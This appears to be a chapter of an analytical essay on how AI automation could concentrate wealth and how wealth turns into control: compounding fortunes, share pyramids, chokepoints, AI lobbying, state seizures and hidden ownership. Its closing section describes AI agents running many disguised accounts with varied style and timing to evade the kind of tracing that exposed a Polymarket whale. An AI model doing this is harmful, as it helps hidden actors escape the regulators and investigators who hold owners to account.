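One per cent of Americans is still more than three million people, too many to count as a small group. Trammell and Patel argue that differences in saving and returns could narrow ownership further, to a handful of people. If one fortune grows 10% a year and another grows 7%, the first doubles relative to the second about every 25 years. Today, rising wages and new entrepreneurs interrupt this process. With full automation, wages would no longer interrupt it, and AI systems owned by existing investors might found the new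 companies. Family trusts could also stop heirs from spending the money, which would otherwise slow the fortune's growth.

Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026), using Forbes figures, puts the combined wealth of the ten richest people at $2.8 trillion and Musk's alone at $890 billion. The United States produces somewhat more than $30 trillion a year, so Musk's fortune already equals almost 3% of annual US output and the top ten's about 9%. These percentages compare accumulated wealth with a single year's output. Americans' total wealth is several times their annual output, so Musk owns well under 1% of that wealth.

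The figures are also unstable. The Bloomberg index put Musk's fortune above $1 trillion in October. International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026) gives $813 billion for 25 November, and TASS's *Musk’s wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026) gives $902 billion for 3 December. Most of the money is in shares whose price depends on hopes of future growth. David Kirsch of the University of Maryland suggests in The Straits Times' *Elon Musk worth $1 trillion in new Forbes list* (2026) that Musk's actual assets might be worth a third of the headline figure. Most of the top ten founded or ran technology companies, and only one inherited his fortune. So the list mainly shows how much a founder can make in one lifetime, and is not yet much evidence about fortunes that compound for generations.

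### Outgrowing the rest of the world

An actor could also come to dominate by growing faster than everyone else for long enough. Suppose it produces 1% of the world's output and grows 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows 3%. Its output relative to everyone else's rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. It produces about 9% of the world's output after ten years, half after about 20, and 99% after about 40.

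The example assumes that the gap in growth rates lasts four decades, during which the actor's output grows about 36,000-fold. It also assumes that the actor never runs out of energy or materials, that nobody copies its methods, and that no government taxes it heavily or seizes it. If its output grew 10% a year instead, the actor would need about 70 years just to reach half.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, gives a reason to expect such a gap to widen. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he notes that AI able to do all human work would let a country turn output into more AI workers, which would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets larger. In his formula, the growth rate is proportional to output. If one country had twice the output of another and started out growing 4% a year to the other's 2%, it would have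 six times the other's output after 20 years and 26 times after 24. The formula makes the larger country's output infinite in year 25, so it can only apply for a limited period. Davidson adds that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a related example of two economies on the same accelerating growth path, with one a step ahead. The leader is about 20 times larger at one point and about 150 times larger one step later. A head start might therefore be enough to create a growing lead, even without better technology or policy.

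Trade weakens the argument considerably. Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single large economy, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the other three quarters if they kept trading among themselves. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States could reach that share if it led in AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Cutting off trade would also be costly, because no country can make advanced chips alone, though a leader growing very fast might accept a temporary loss.

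Davidson takes most seriously the objection that others can copy the leading country. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, and a German manufacturer could use them to build better robots in its existing factories. The robots would then be in Germany, and competition between the AI companies could leave much of the profit there too. To prevent this, the leading country would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. One commenter in the LessWrong thread *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets would leak less once AI systems did the research, because few humans would know anything worth telling. That might stop spies, but others could still buy a robot and take it apart to copy it.

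A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled this every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. He at first expected each doubling to take about a year, so the same growth would take nine years and give competitors time to catch up. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible after an intelligence explosion, but still considers the scenario unlikely. The company would also need a monopoly on the best AI, and would have to build an industrial base larger than everyone else's while its own government had strong national security reasons to stop it.

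### Property and the power of states

All of these calculations treat ownership as fixed, but a claim to own half the world is only worth something if others respect it. Thompson finds it odd that the property laws of 2025 would stay in place if AI became so capable. He expects that ideas about property would change considerably if machines made everything abundant.

Mowshowitz says that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows easily from their hidden assumptions. These are that humans would remain the main owners of capital, invest sensibly in a world full of minds better than theirs, and keep their property however large it became. He doubts all three. If AI systems could own capital, they would presumably invest it better than people and end up with most of it. If humans stayed in control through democratic governments, he expects those governments would tax or confiscate extreme fortunes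 long before anyone owned a galaxy.

Trammell and Patel partly agree. They think redistribution would become easier as long as democracy lasted, because a government would no longer need to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work. But citizens might not be able to make a government act once it no longer needed their labour. A seizure would also not necessarily spread power. If a state took over a company that owned most of the world's robots, the people running the state would control the robots. The prospect of seizure is therefore a good reason to doubt that private owners would end up with everything, but a much weaker reason to doubt that some small group would.

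### Proposals for sharing the returns

Trammell and Patel recommend a steep tax on capital that rises with wealth, with especially high rates on large inheritances. Albrecht objects that workers might end up paying for it. If savers insist on 4% after tax, a 50% tax on capital income means they need 8% before tax. Investors build fewer machines until the return reaches 8%, and workers with fewer machines earn less. A worldwide tax would not solve this, because people can always save less. But a government can pay the revenue out to workers, and as labour's share of income shrinks, those payments matter more to them than the lost wages. Albrecht's objection is strongest in the early decades, when most people still live on their wages.

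Capital can also move between countries. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country has twice as much capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, and within a year at a 100% return. Governments have some power over tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But the economy of a haven full of robot factories might outgrow those of the countries trying to punish it.

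Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Nobody can move land abroad, but Trammell and Patel put the share of natural resources in world income at only about 5%, which limits what a land tax could raise. A tax on consumption discourages saving less than a tax on capital does, but it leaves the machines with their owners, which is the main issue for anyone worried about power. Growiec and colleagues find that a tax on the use of AI models would help only temporarily, because in their model the money ends up with hardware owners.

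Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a claim to part of the income from capital, for example through a public fund that holds shares in AI companies. Unlike a fixed basic income, the payments grow with the capital stock. People must not be able to sell their claims, or ownership would gradually concentrate in a few hands again. Of the policies they compare, only this one spreads ownership itself. The managers of such a fund would still vote on behalf of millions of people, so how citizens choose and dismiss them would matter a great deal.

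Under a windfall clause, which needs no new tax, an AI company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever exceed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's output, now more than $1 trillion a year. Companies may be willing to sign because most will never make that much, so the promise costs them little today. The clause would be hardest to enforce once it took effect, because the company would then be richer than most governments. A company that kept its promise would also still own and control its data centres and robots.

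## How wealth is turned into control over others

Owning data centres and robots gives control over those machines, but not over other people. Rich actors can openly gain control over people by running companies that mostly belong to others, cutting off services that others need, and paying for election campaigns. A state enforces the laws that govern all of these methods, so how much control money buys also depends on what the state tolerates.

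### Controlling more than one owns

A majority shareholder can usually choose a company's directors, and through them its managers. So 51% of the shares gives control over all of the company's money. A share pyramid repeats this through a chain of companies. Suppose an investor owns 51% of company A, A owns 51% of B, B owns 51% of C, and neither A nor B owns anything else. If C has $100 million of capital, B supplied $51 million of it. A supplied 51% of B's money, about $26 million, and the investor supplied 51% of A's, about $13 million. Other people supplied the remaining $87 million, but the investor picks the directors at every level. With five levels instead of three, the investor would need only about $3.5 million to control the same $100 million.

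Dual-class shares have a similar effect within a single company. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only about 9.1% of the shares for a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has well over half of the votes at Meta with less than a sixth of its shares. The other shareholders can sell, but they can't remove him. This is control in Weber's sense, because managers follow the owner's orders, but it is limited to the company, which employees and customers can leave.

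Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, tried to measure this kind of control worldwide. They started from 43,060 transnational corporations in a company database from 2007, and followed the recorded shareholdings up to the owners and down to the subsidiaries. This produced a network of about 600,000 companies and people with about a million ownership ties. They then credited each shareholder with the revenue it controlled:

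control of i = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ × (revenue of j + control of j)

Under their main rule, Cᵢⱼ is 1 if i owns more than half of j, and 0 otherwise. The investor at the top of the pyramid therefore gets credit for all the revenue of A, B and C. When companies own shares in each other, the formula would count the same revenue repeatedly, so the researchers corrected for this. They also tried two rules under which smaller shareholders keep some control, and got similar results.

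The top 737 shareholders, or 0.61% of the total, held 80% of the control over transnational corporations' revenue. Revenue was less concentrated, with the top 4.35% of corporations earning 80% of it. A core of 147 corporations, which mostly owned one another, held nearly 40% of the control. About three quarters of the core were financial firms. Some corporations' control did not match their size. Walmart, for example, was near the top by revenue, but its control score was zero because it owned no shares in other transnational corporations.

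The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam objected in New Scientist at the time that ownership doesn't always bring control, because fund managers hold most shares and may not try to direct the companies. Vitali and colleagues partly accept this. They claim only that the top shareholders could exert considerable control, and they write that no study has shown or ruled out that the core ever acted as a bloc. Lehman Brothers, a member of the core, went bankrupt the year after the data were collected and could not get the other members to rescue it. The study is good evidence that voting rights are far more concentrated than revenue, but it does little to show that a group of people is using them together.

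### Chokepoints

A company can control its customers without owning shares in them if it supplies something they can't do without. A chokepoint is such a service or supply that one actor can cut off. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why global networks tend to develop chokepoints. Because of network effects, newcomers connect to whichever hub already has the most connections, so most of the traffic comes to pass through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell. It can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

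SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, carries the payment instructions that more than 11,000 banks and other institutions send one another, but doesn't move the money itself. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly used subpoenas to get records of these messages from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia, and searched them for terrorist finance. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. In 2012, after pressure from the US Congress and a binding order from the European Union, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil. Iran made reconnection one of its aims in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

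The banks that owned SWIFT had not chosen either policy. In this case, legal authority over the hub mattered more than owning it. But *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term to cover any "actor" that exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, including private owners.

Elon Musk gained power over a military operation through Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX. Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink after the Russian invasion of 2022. That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to activate the service near Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in a major act of war. A private individual had decided whether one state could carry out an attack on another, and Ukraine had nobody to appeal to. Musk said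 he would have switched the service on if the American president had ordered it. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine, which gave the US government more say over the service.

Using a chokepoint also tends to weaken it, because others then have a reason to build a substitute. Russia and China have developed their own payment messaging systems, and the European Union has ordered its own satellite network. But these projects take years, which is too long for a country that loses its communications during a war.

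### What the AI industry spent on the 2026 midterms

American law limits how much a person can give to a candidate, but a super PAC, a type of political committee, can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it supports. Two rival networks of these committees spent money from the AI industry on the November 2026 congressional elections.

Leading the Future, a political network, wants light federal regulation of AI. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026), which draws on Federal Election Commission (FEC) records, reports that the network had $125 million from donors who included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) attributes the $125 million to the network's own account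 of its fundraising in 2025, and reports that its main committee's FEC filing showed $50.3 million. The network also has a nonprofit arm that can run advertisements on political issues without naming its donors. Public First wants stricter regulation, and Scripps News reports that its committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future had a much higher win rate, but it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won without its help. According to The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, relayed by HR NEWS, the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries, where parties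 choose their candidates, and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, while Public First spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost, and many people saw this as proof of what the industry's money could do, even though the side with less money had won. The result also hurt the winners, because OpenAI's employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation.

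In November, Darline Graham lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state, despite millions from committees linked to the AI industry. NDTV Profit reports more than $4.1 million, while UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* counts $4.8 million from two committees. Musk spent far more, over $445 million across the country. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of this went to support Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all of the statewide races. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, so being publicly linked to the industry's money had become a risk.

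Winning candidates don't have to obey their donors, so campaign spending can buy some influence without giving donors control in Weber's sense. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Political spending may work better for stopping laws than for passing them. A federal law must pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. A donor who wants no regulation therefore needs to win over only a minority of senators. The donations were also small relative to the donors' wealth. Musk's $445 million was about 0.05% of his fortune, like a household with $200,000 spending $100. He could afford to spend this much on many more losing elections, though spending more might have put off more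 Texan voters.

### Whether money buys policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known test of who gets their way in American politics over decades. Gilens had collected survey questions about 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. He estimated what share of people at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles supported each one, recorded the positions of 43 large interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

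The views of middle-income people predicted policy when considered alone, but their effect fell almost to zero once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups. Proposals passed about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported them, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. Newspapers reported the study as showing that America was an oligarchy.

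The affluent and the middle usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell which group the government responds to. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of 1,779 policy proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens (2015), replying to an earlier critic in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, argued that citizens do not cause an outcome if they get it only because richer people also want it. This seems right, but it means that influence has to be judged by the disagreements, which the affluent won only slightly more often.

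Other critics questioned the statistics. Bashir (2015) used simulated data to argue that the 2014 method greatly underestimates the influence of the middle, and Gilens and Page disputed his simulation in a published reply. The latest critique, Enns's *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), examines the analyses in which Gilens kept only the proposals where the support of two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Selecting proposals this way can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists in each part of the data disappears in the combined data, even though it seems like a sensible way to separate the groups.

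In an invented example, proposals with more support among the rich than the poor pass 40% of the time when 20% of the poor support them, and 50% of the time when 40% do. Proposals with more support among the poor pass 35% of the time when 60% of the poor support them, and 45% of the time when 80% do. In both groups of proposals, 20 more points of support among the poor add 10 points to the chance of passing. But the best-fitting straight line through all four points is flat, so the poor appear to have no influence.

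Enns tested this by creating 1,000 artificial datasets in which the rich and the poor had equal influence. Gilens's method gave the poor an average score of −0.01 and the rich 0.49, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 it gives on the real data. So Gilens's result is what one would expect even if policy responded equally to both groups. When Enns corrected for the paradox, the real scores became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the rich.

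This doesn't prove that the poor have influence. Enns also created data in which only the rich influenced policy, and a corrected method still gave rich and poor nearly equal scores because their opinions are so similar. He concludes that the real data aren't enough to determine whose preferences the government follows. When he treated the public as one group, policy followed both public opinion and the positions of business groups, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

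A more basic problem is that the affluent people in this research are much less wealthy than the very rich people whom theories of oligarchy describe. An American family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns points out is what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Even after the correction, proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to pass, and Enns thinks that billionaires or large corporations with similar preferences could be part of the reason. The surveys also leave out any proposal that money kept off the agenda entirely. The research therefore gives little support to the claim that ordinary voters have no influence, and it doesn't measure how much influence billionaires have.

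### When a state overrules the rich

Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia in 2003. He controlled the oil company Yukos and gave money to opposition parties. That October, armed officers arrested him on his private jet. A court convicted him of fraud and tax evasion, and he spent ten years in prison. The state auctioned the main part of Yukos to an unknown company, which the state oil firm Rosneft bought within days. His money had given him a great deal of influence, but it could not protect him once the people who commanded the police decided to act.

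Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, owned only about 10% of the payments company Ant Group but controlled more than half of its votes through other entities. In October 2020, he criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ant was about to sell roughly $35 billion of shares in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history, and regulators stopped the sale two days before trading was due to begin. In 2023, Ant announced a restructuring that left Ma with about 6% of the votes. His control of the company therefore lasted only as long as the Chinese government allowed.

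The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, is a milder case in a country with independent courts. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its AI model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded on 24 February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days, and that Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

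Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each designation. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under the first law was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, while the second covers "any person", so under the second the government did not need to show that Anthropic meant any harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the company has challenged the second ruling. The department told MeriTalk that it no longer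 uses Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

The government argued in court that relying on Anthropic's model created a chokepoint. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. One can see the exclusion as a state refusing to let a private supplier decide how it fights, or as a state punishing a company for insisting on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons. Either way, Anthropic lost a customer but kept its terms, its other business and its freedom to sue, whereas Khodorkovsky lost nearly everything.

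These cases are a biased sample, because a rich person who gets a law changed quietly never has a public confrontation with the state. All three also involve a government acting against someone under its own jurisdiction. Ukraine had no authority over SpaceX and had to accept Musk's decision. So wealth gives the firmest control over people who can't easily replace what the owner supplies and whose government has no authority over the owner. At home, that control lasts only while the state is unwilling or unable to step in.

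A state may be unable to intervene against a company it depends on too heavily. The Department of War could drop Claude within months because several other companies sell models of similar quality. If one developer were years ahead of the rest, and the army and the tax office ran on its systems, an order to stop using those systems would do the government far more damage, and the company could probably refuse the government's demands.

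## How owners and traders hide their identity

A government can only overrule an owner if it knows who the owner is. Khodorkovsky and Ma were among the most famous people in their countries, so the authorities knew whom to arrest or regulate. The Omega Team hid by putting shell companies and invented people between itself and everything it bought. Real owners and traders use similar methods, often legally, though some have stayed hidden for much less time than the Omegas did.

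### Owners on paper and owners in fact

The simplest method is to let a company own the asset. Suppose a house belongs to a company in one country, which belongs to a company in another, which belongs to a trust in a third. An investigator who looks up the house finds only the first company. She must then ask the authorities in each country, and each answer may take months and lead only to the next name. The final person named may be a nominee, someone listed as a director or shareholder who follows another person's instructions.

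These arrangements also have honest uses. In the 1960s, Walt Disney's company bought about 27,000 acres of Florida through companies with unrelated names, because the landowners would have raised their prices if they had known who was buying. A newspaper revealed the buyer in 1965.

Laws look past the names on paper to a company's beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it. Most laws count anyone with about 25% of the shares or votes, but an owner can easily stay below such a threshold. Someone who owns 60% of company A, which owns 40% of company B, has an indirect stake of 60% × 40% = 24% in B, just under the threshold, even though they decide how A votes its whole 40%. Laws therefore usually also count people who control a company in other ways, such as through a right to appoint most of its directors.

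Stock markets have lower disclosure thresholds, because other investors want to know early if someone is building a large stake. In the United States, an investor who passes 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it publicly, and in Britain the threshold is generally 3%. In these American rules, "beneficial owner" means anyone with the power to vote or sell the shares, so it can be a fund rather than a person. Rules on acting in concert stop investors from avoiding disclosure just by splitting a stake. If three investors with 4% each agree to vote together, the law treats them as one investor with 12%. But the authorities have to prove the agreement, which is difficult if nobody wrote it down.

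### Asking strangers for an anonymous company

International standards require firms that set up companies to check who their customers are. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms do this by sending more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of them in 182 countries, asking for companies that nobody could trace to the customer. The researchers posed as 21 invented people, according to a 2014 Global Anticorruption Blog post by one of the three, also titled *Global Shell Games*.

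The standard email came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, who wanted confidentiality and lower taxes. Other versions should have worried the firms more. In one, the customer worked in government purchasing in a country with widespread corruption, which suggests that he took bribes. In another, he came from a country that many people associate with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails from ordinary customers mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra for secrecy. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so differences in the replies should be due to the emails rather than to the kind of firm that received them.

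In 48% of the replies the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms reminded of the rules were no more likely to follow them, and firms offered extra money were much less likely to ask for documents. The apparent terrorist financier got fewer replies and fewer offers, but some firms were still willing to help him.

The least expected result was that firms in tax havens obeyed corporate transparency rules significantly more often than firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This is reported in AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a summary by the research team. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), which analyzed 1,639 firms, also found that firms in OECD countries complied less than those in developing countries. A likely reason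 is that rich countries had spent years threatening small tax havens with blacklists, while nobody was in a position to threaten the United States.

The 48% is a share of replies, and some of the many firms that never answered may have been refusing. A firm that asked for no identification by email might still have asked for a passport before it finished the paperwork. A shell company is also of limited use without a bank account, so the group later set up real shell companies with different risk profiles and had them request accounts from thousands of banks. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) describes this as a test of whether banks screen customers by risk, as the rules demand, or mostly follow a fixed script.

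The original emails also date from 2011–12, and many countries have tightened their rules since. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in 2020–21, bringing the total to over 12,000 emails, and compared the replies with data on how each country's secrecy rules had changed. The 48% is therefore good evidence that written rules can fail on a large scale, but not a reliable estimate of how often they fail today.

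### Archegos and the stakes that nobody added up

An investor can also profit from shares without owning them. In a total return swap, a bank buys shares and pays the investor any gain, while the investor pays the bank any loss plus a fee. The investor deposits only a fraction of the shares' price, called the margin. Because the bank is the registered owner, the investor's name doesn't appear on the share register, and the position normally doesn't count towards the 5% disclosure threshold.

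Bill Hwang used such swaps at Archegos, a New York firm that managed his own fortune and so did not have to report its holdings as large hedge funds do. The NZ Herald reports that Archegos would typically buy a company's shares directly until it approached 5% and then switch to swaps. According to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals*, it spread the swaps over at least ten banks and brokers, each of which could see little or nothing of Archegos's dealings with the others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Charged in Connection with Multibillion-Dollar Collapse of Archegos Capital Management* alleged that by 24 March 2021 Hwang effectively controlled more than half of the freely trading shares of the media company Viacom, and that nobody outside Archegos knew.

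Archegos's positions grew because its buying pushed prices up, the banks credited it with the gains, and it used those gains as margin for more buying. The SEC (2022), the US markets regulator, alleged that Archegos grew from $1.5 billion to more than $36 billion in the year to March 2021, while its positions rose from $10 billion to $160 billion.

Credit Suisse's terms made this particularly easy. Its *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) recounts that in 2019 it cut the standard margin on Archegos's swaps to 7.5%, so that $1 of deposit supported about $13 of shares. The deposit also stayed fixed in dollars, so if $100 of shares doubled in price, the original $7.50 covered less than 4% of their value.

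Credit Suisse knew that its client was Archegos and knew a good deal about the danger. In August 2020 it estimated that it could lose almost $530 million if Archegos defaulted, against an internal limit of $20 million. In February 2021 an analyst worried that Archegos held the same positions at other banks. On 8 March a committee heard that Archegos's positions at the bank came to $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest client in the same business. Over the following two weeks the bank nevertheless paid Archegos $2.4 billion of spare margin. The report concludes that the risks "were conspicuous". Archegos hid its total positions from the banks, but at least one of them had enough information to act and chose not to upset a client.

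The concealment lasted about a year and ended because Archegos ran short of money, not because a regulator or rival intervened. Viacom's shares fell in the week of 22 March, and the banks demanded more margin than Archegos could pay. On 25 March, Archegos told its brokers that it had $120 billion of positions and only $9–10 billion of its own money left, so a further loss of about 8% would have wiped it out. It defaulted the next day. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. Debt therefore limited how long Archegos could keep its positions secret, because lenders ask questions when prices fall. An actor that paid for everything from its own revenue, like the Omega Team, would not face that limit.

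Reuters' *Archegos’ Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud that cost banks $12b* reports that a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, that he received an 18-year sentence, and that he applied for a pardon in 2025. The fraud consisted of lying to banks. Holding large positions through swaps is legal, and Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Get Receptive Judges in Archegos Appeal* (2025) describes appeal judges pointing out, in a related lawsuit, that the SEC allows it. Since November 2021, dealers have had to report their swaps to databases that the SEC can search, which makes it easier for the SEC, but not for the public, to add up one client's positions.

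Swaps also carry no votes, so Hwang could move Viacom's share price but not choose its directors. Derivatives can still help an investor prepare a takeover. In October 2008 the carmaker Porsche announced that it owned 42.6% of Volkswagen and had options tied to another 31.5%. German law at the time did not require it to disclose the options. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20%, so almost no shares remained for anyone else to buy. But Porsche had also borrowed heavily, and Volkswagen eventually took it over.

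### The trader with eleven accounts

Users of Polymarket, a betting site that uses cryptocurrency, trade through wallets, which are accounts on a shared public ledger of transactions called a blockchain. Anyone can see what a wallet buys and when, but the ledger doesn't show who controls it. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several wallets and that several people may share one.

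Before the US election of November 2024, four accounts bet about $45 million on Donald Trump to win. *A French whale has bet $45 million on a Trump win* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported that one of them made more than 450 bets in ten hours, ranging from less than $5 to tens of thousands of dollars. Some people feared that the trader wanted to change voters' view of the race by moving the odds. The trader, who called himself Théo, said he had no political agenda and only wanted a better price (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The French 'whale' who made massive pro-Trump bets*, 2024).

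His explanation makes financial sense. Suppose a bet that pays $1 costs 60 cents, so $30 million buys 50 million bets. If other traders notice a huge buyer and the average price rises to 66 cents, the same money buys only about 45.5 million, and a win pays about $4.5 million less. A trader who only wants profit therefore has a good reason to look like several small traders, so it is hard to infer a political plan from the disguise alone.

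Bloomberg's *Election-Betting Site Polymarket Says Trump Whale Identified as French Trader* (2024) reported that Polymarket investigated after people began asking about the bets. On 24 October, Polymarket said that one person, a French national with a background in finance, controlled the four accounts. Two days after the election, Bloomberg's *New Analysis Boosts Trump Whale’s Polymarket Haul to $85 Million* (2024) raised the number of accounts to as many as 11 and his estimated profit from $48 million to more than $85 million. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, had noticed similar betting patterns and found that ten of the accounts sent their winnings to the same two accounts at crypto exchanges.

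He told The Free Press after the election that he would keep his pseudonym for the safety of his children and because his family and friends did not know how rich he was. Another trader made about $300,000 by betting on President Biden's last-minute pardons in January 2025. Fifteen months later, NPR's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026) reported that the public still didn't know who the trader was.

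Public ledgers make it fairly easy to connect accounts with one another, but connecting them with a person usually takes a court or an official with a reason to ask. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* explains that the trail frequently ends at a company that holds money for thousands of customers at once, and only someone with the power to demand the company's records can find out which customer it was.

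### Ownership registers in late 2026

For a long time, most American states let people form companies without saying who owned them. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required companies to start reporting their beneficial owners in January 2024 to FinCEN, the financial crimes unit of the US Treasury. The register was never open to the public, but investigators could use it. In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule exempting American companies and American owners. On 11 August 2026 it announced that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the data it already held on Americans (U.S. Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The permanent rule took effect on 14 August, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026).

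The Treasury argues that the reports burdened millions of law-abiding small businesses, as almost any register that covers everyone would. But foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners, while companies formed there are exempt even if foreigners own them. Anyone who wants to stay hidden can therefore form a company in the United States instead. The law firm Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) says this is "not necessarily" the end of the act for domestic companies. Congress has not repealed it, so a later administration could restore the requirement, though it would have to collect the deleted data again.

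The European Union had gone further than the United States, then partly reversed course. A 2018 directive opened the registers of beneficial owners to everyone. In November 2022, in a case from Luxembourg, the EU's Court of Justice struck this down because public access interfered too much with privacy. Several countries closed their registers to the public within days. Rules adopted in 2024 give access to people with a legitimate interest, which journalists, researchers and campaign groups working on financial crime are presumed to have. Member states had until July 2026 to put these rules into national law. A separate regulation, which applies from July 2027, sets a common ownership threshold of 25% that the Commission can lower to 15% for riskier kinds of company.

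Since 2016, Britain's free public register has listed people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes or control it in other ways. For years Companies House, which runs the register, did little to check the entries, so people could file invented names. Since November 2025, new directors and owners have had to prove their identity, with a one-year transition period for existing ones. This makes it harder to invent a person, as the Omegas did, but a nominee with a real passport can still pass the check.

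### When AI agents hold the accounts

Splitting an operation into many small ones has always taken work, because someone has to run each account, answer the bank's emails and keep the stories consistent. *Global Shell Games* needed a team of research assistants just to write as 21 people. An AI agent could do much of this cheaply. It could also give each account its own style and timing, which would weaken the kind of clue that led Chainalysis to Théo. Freelancers who get their instructions and pay online might not know whether their client is a person, let alone whom the client works for.

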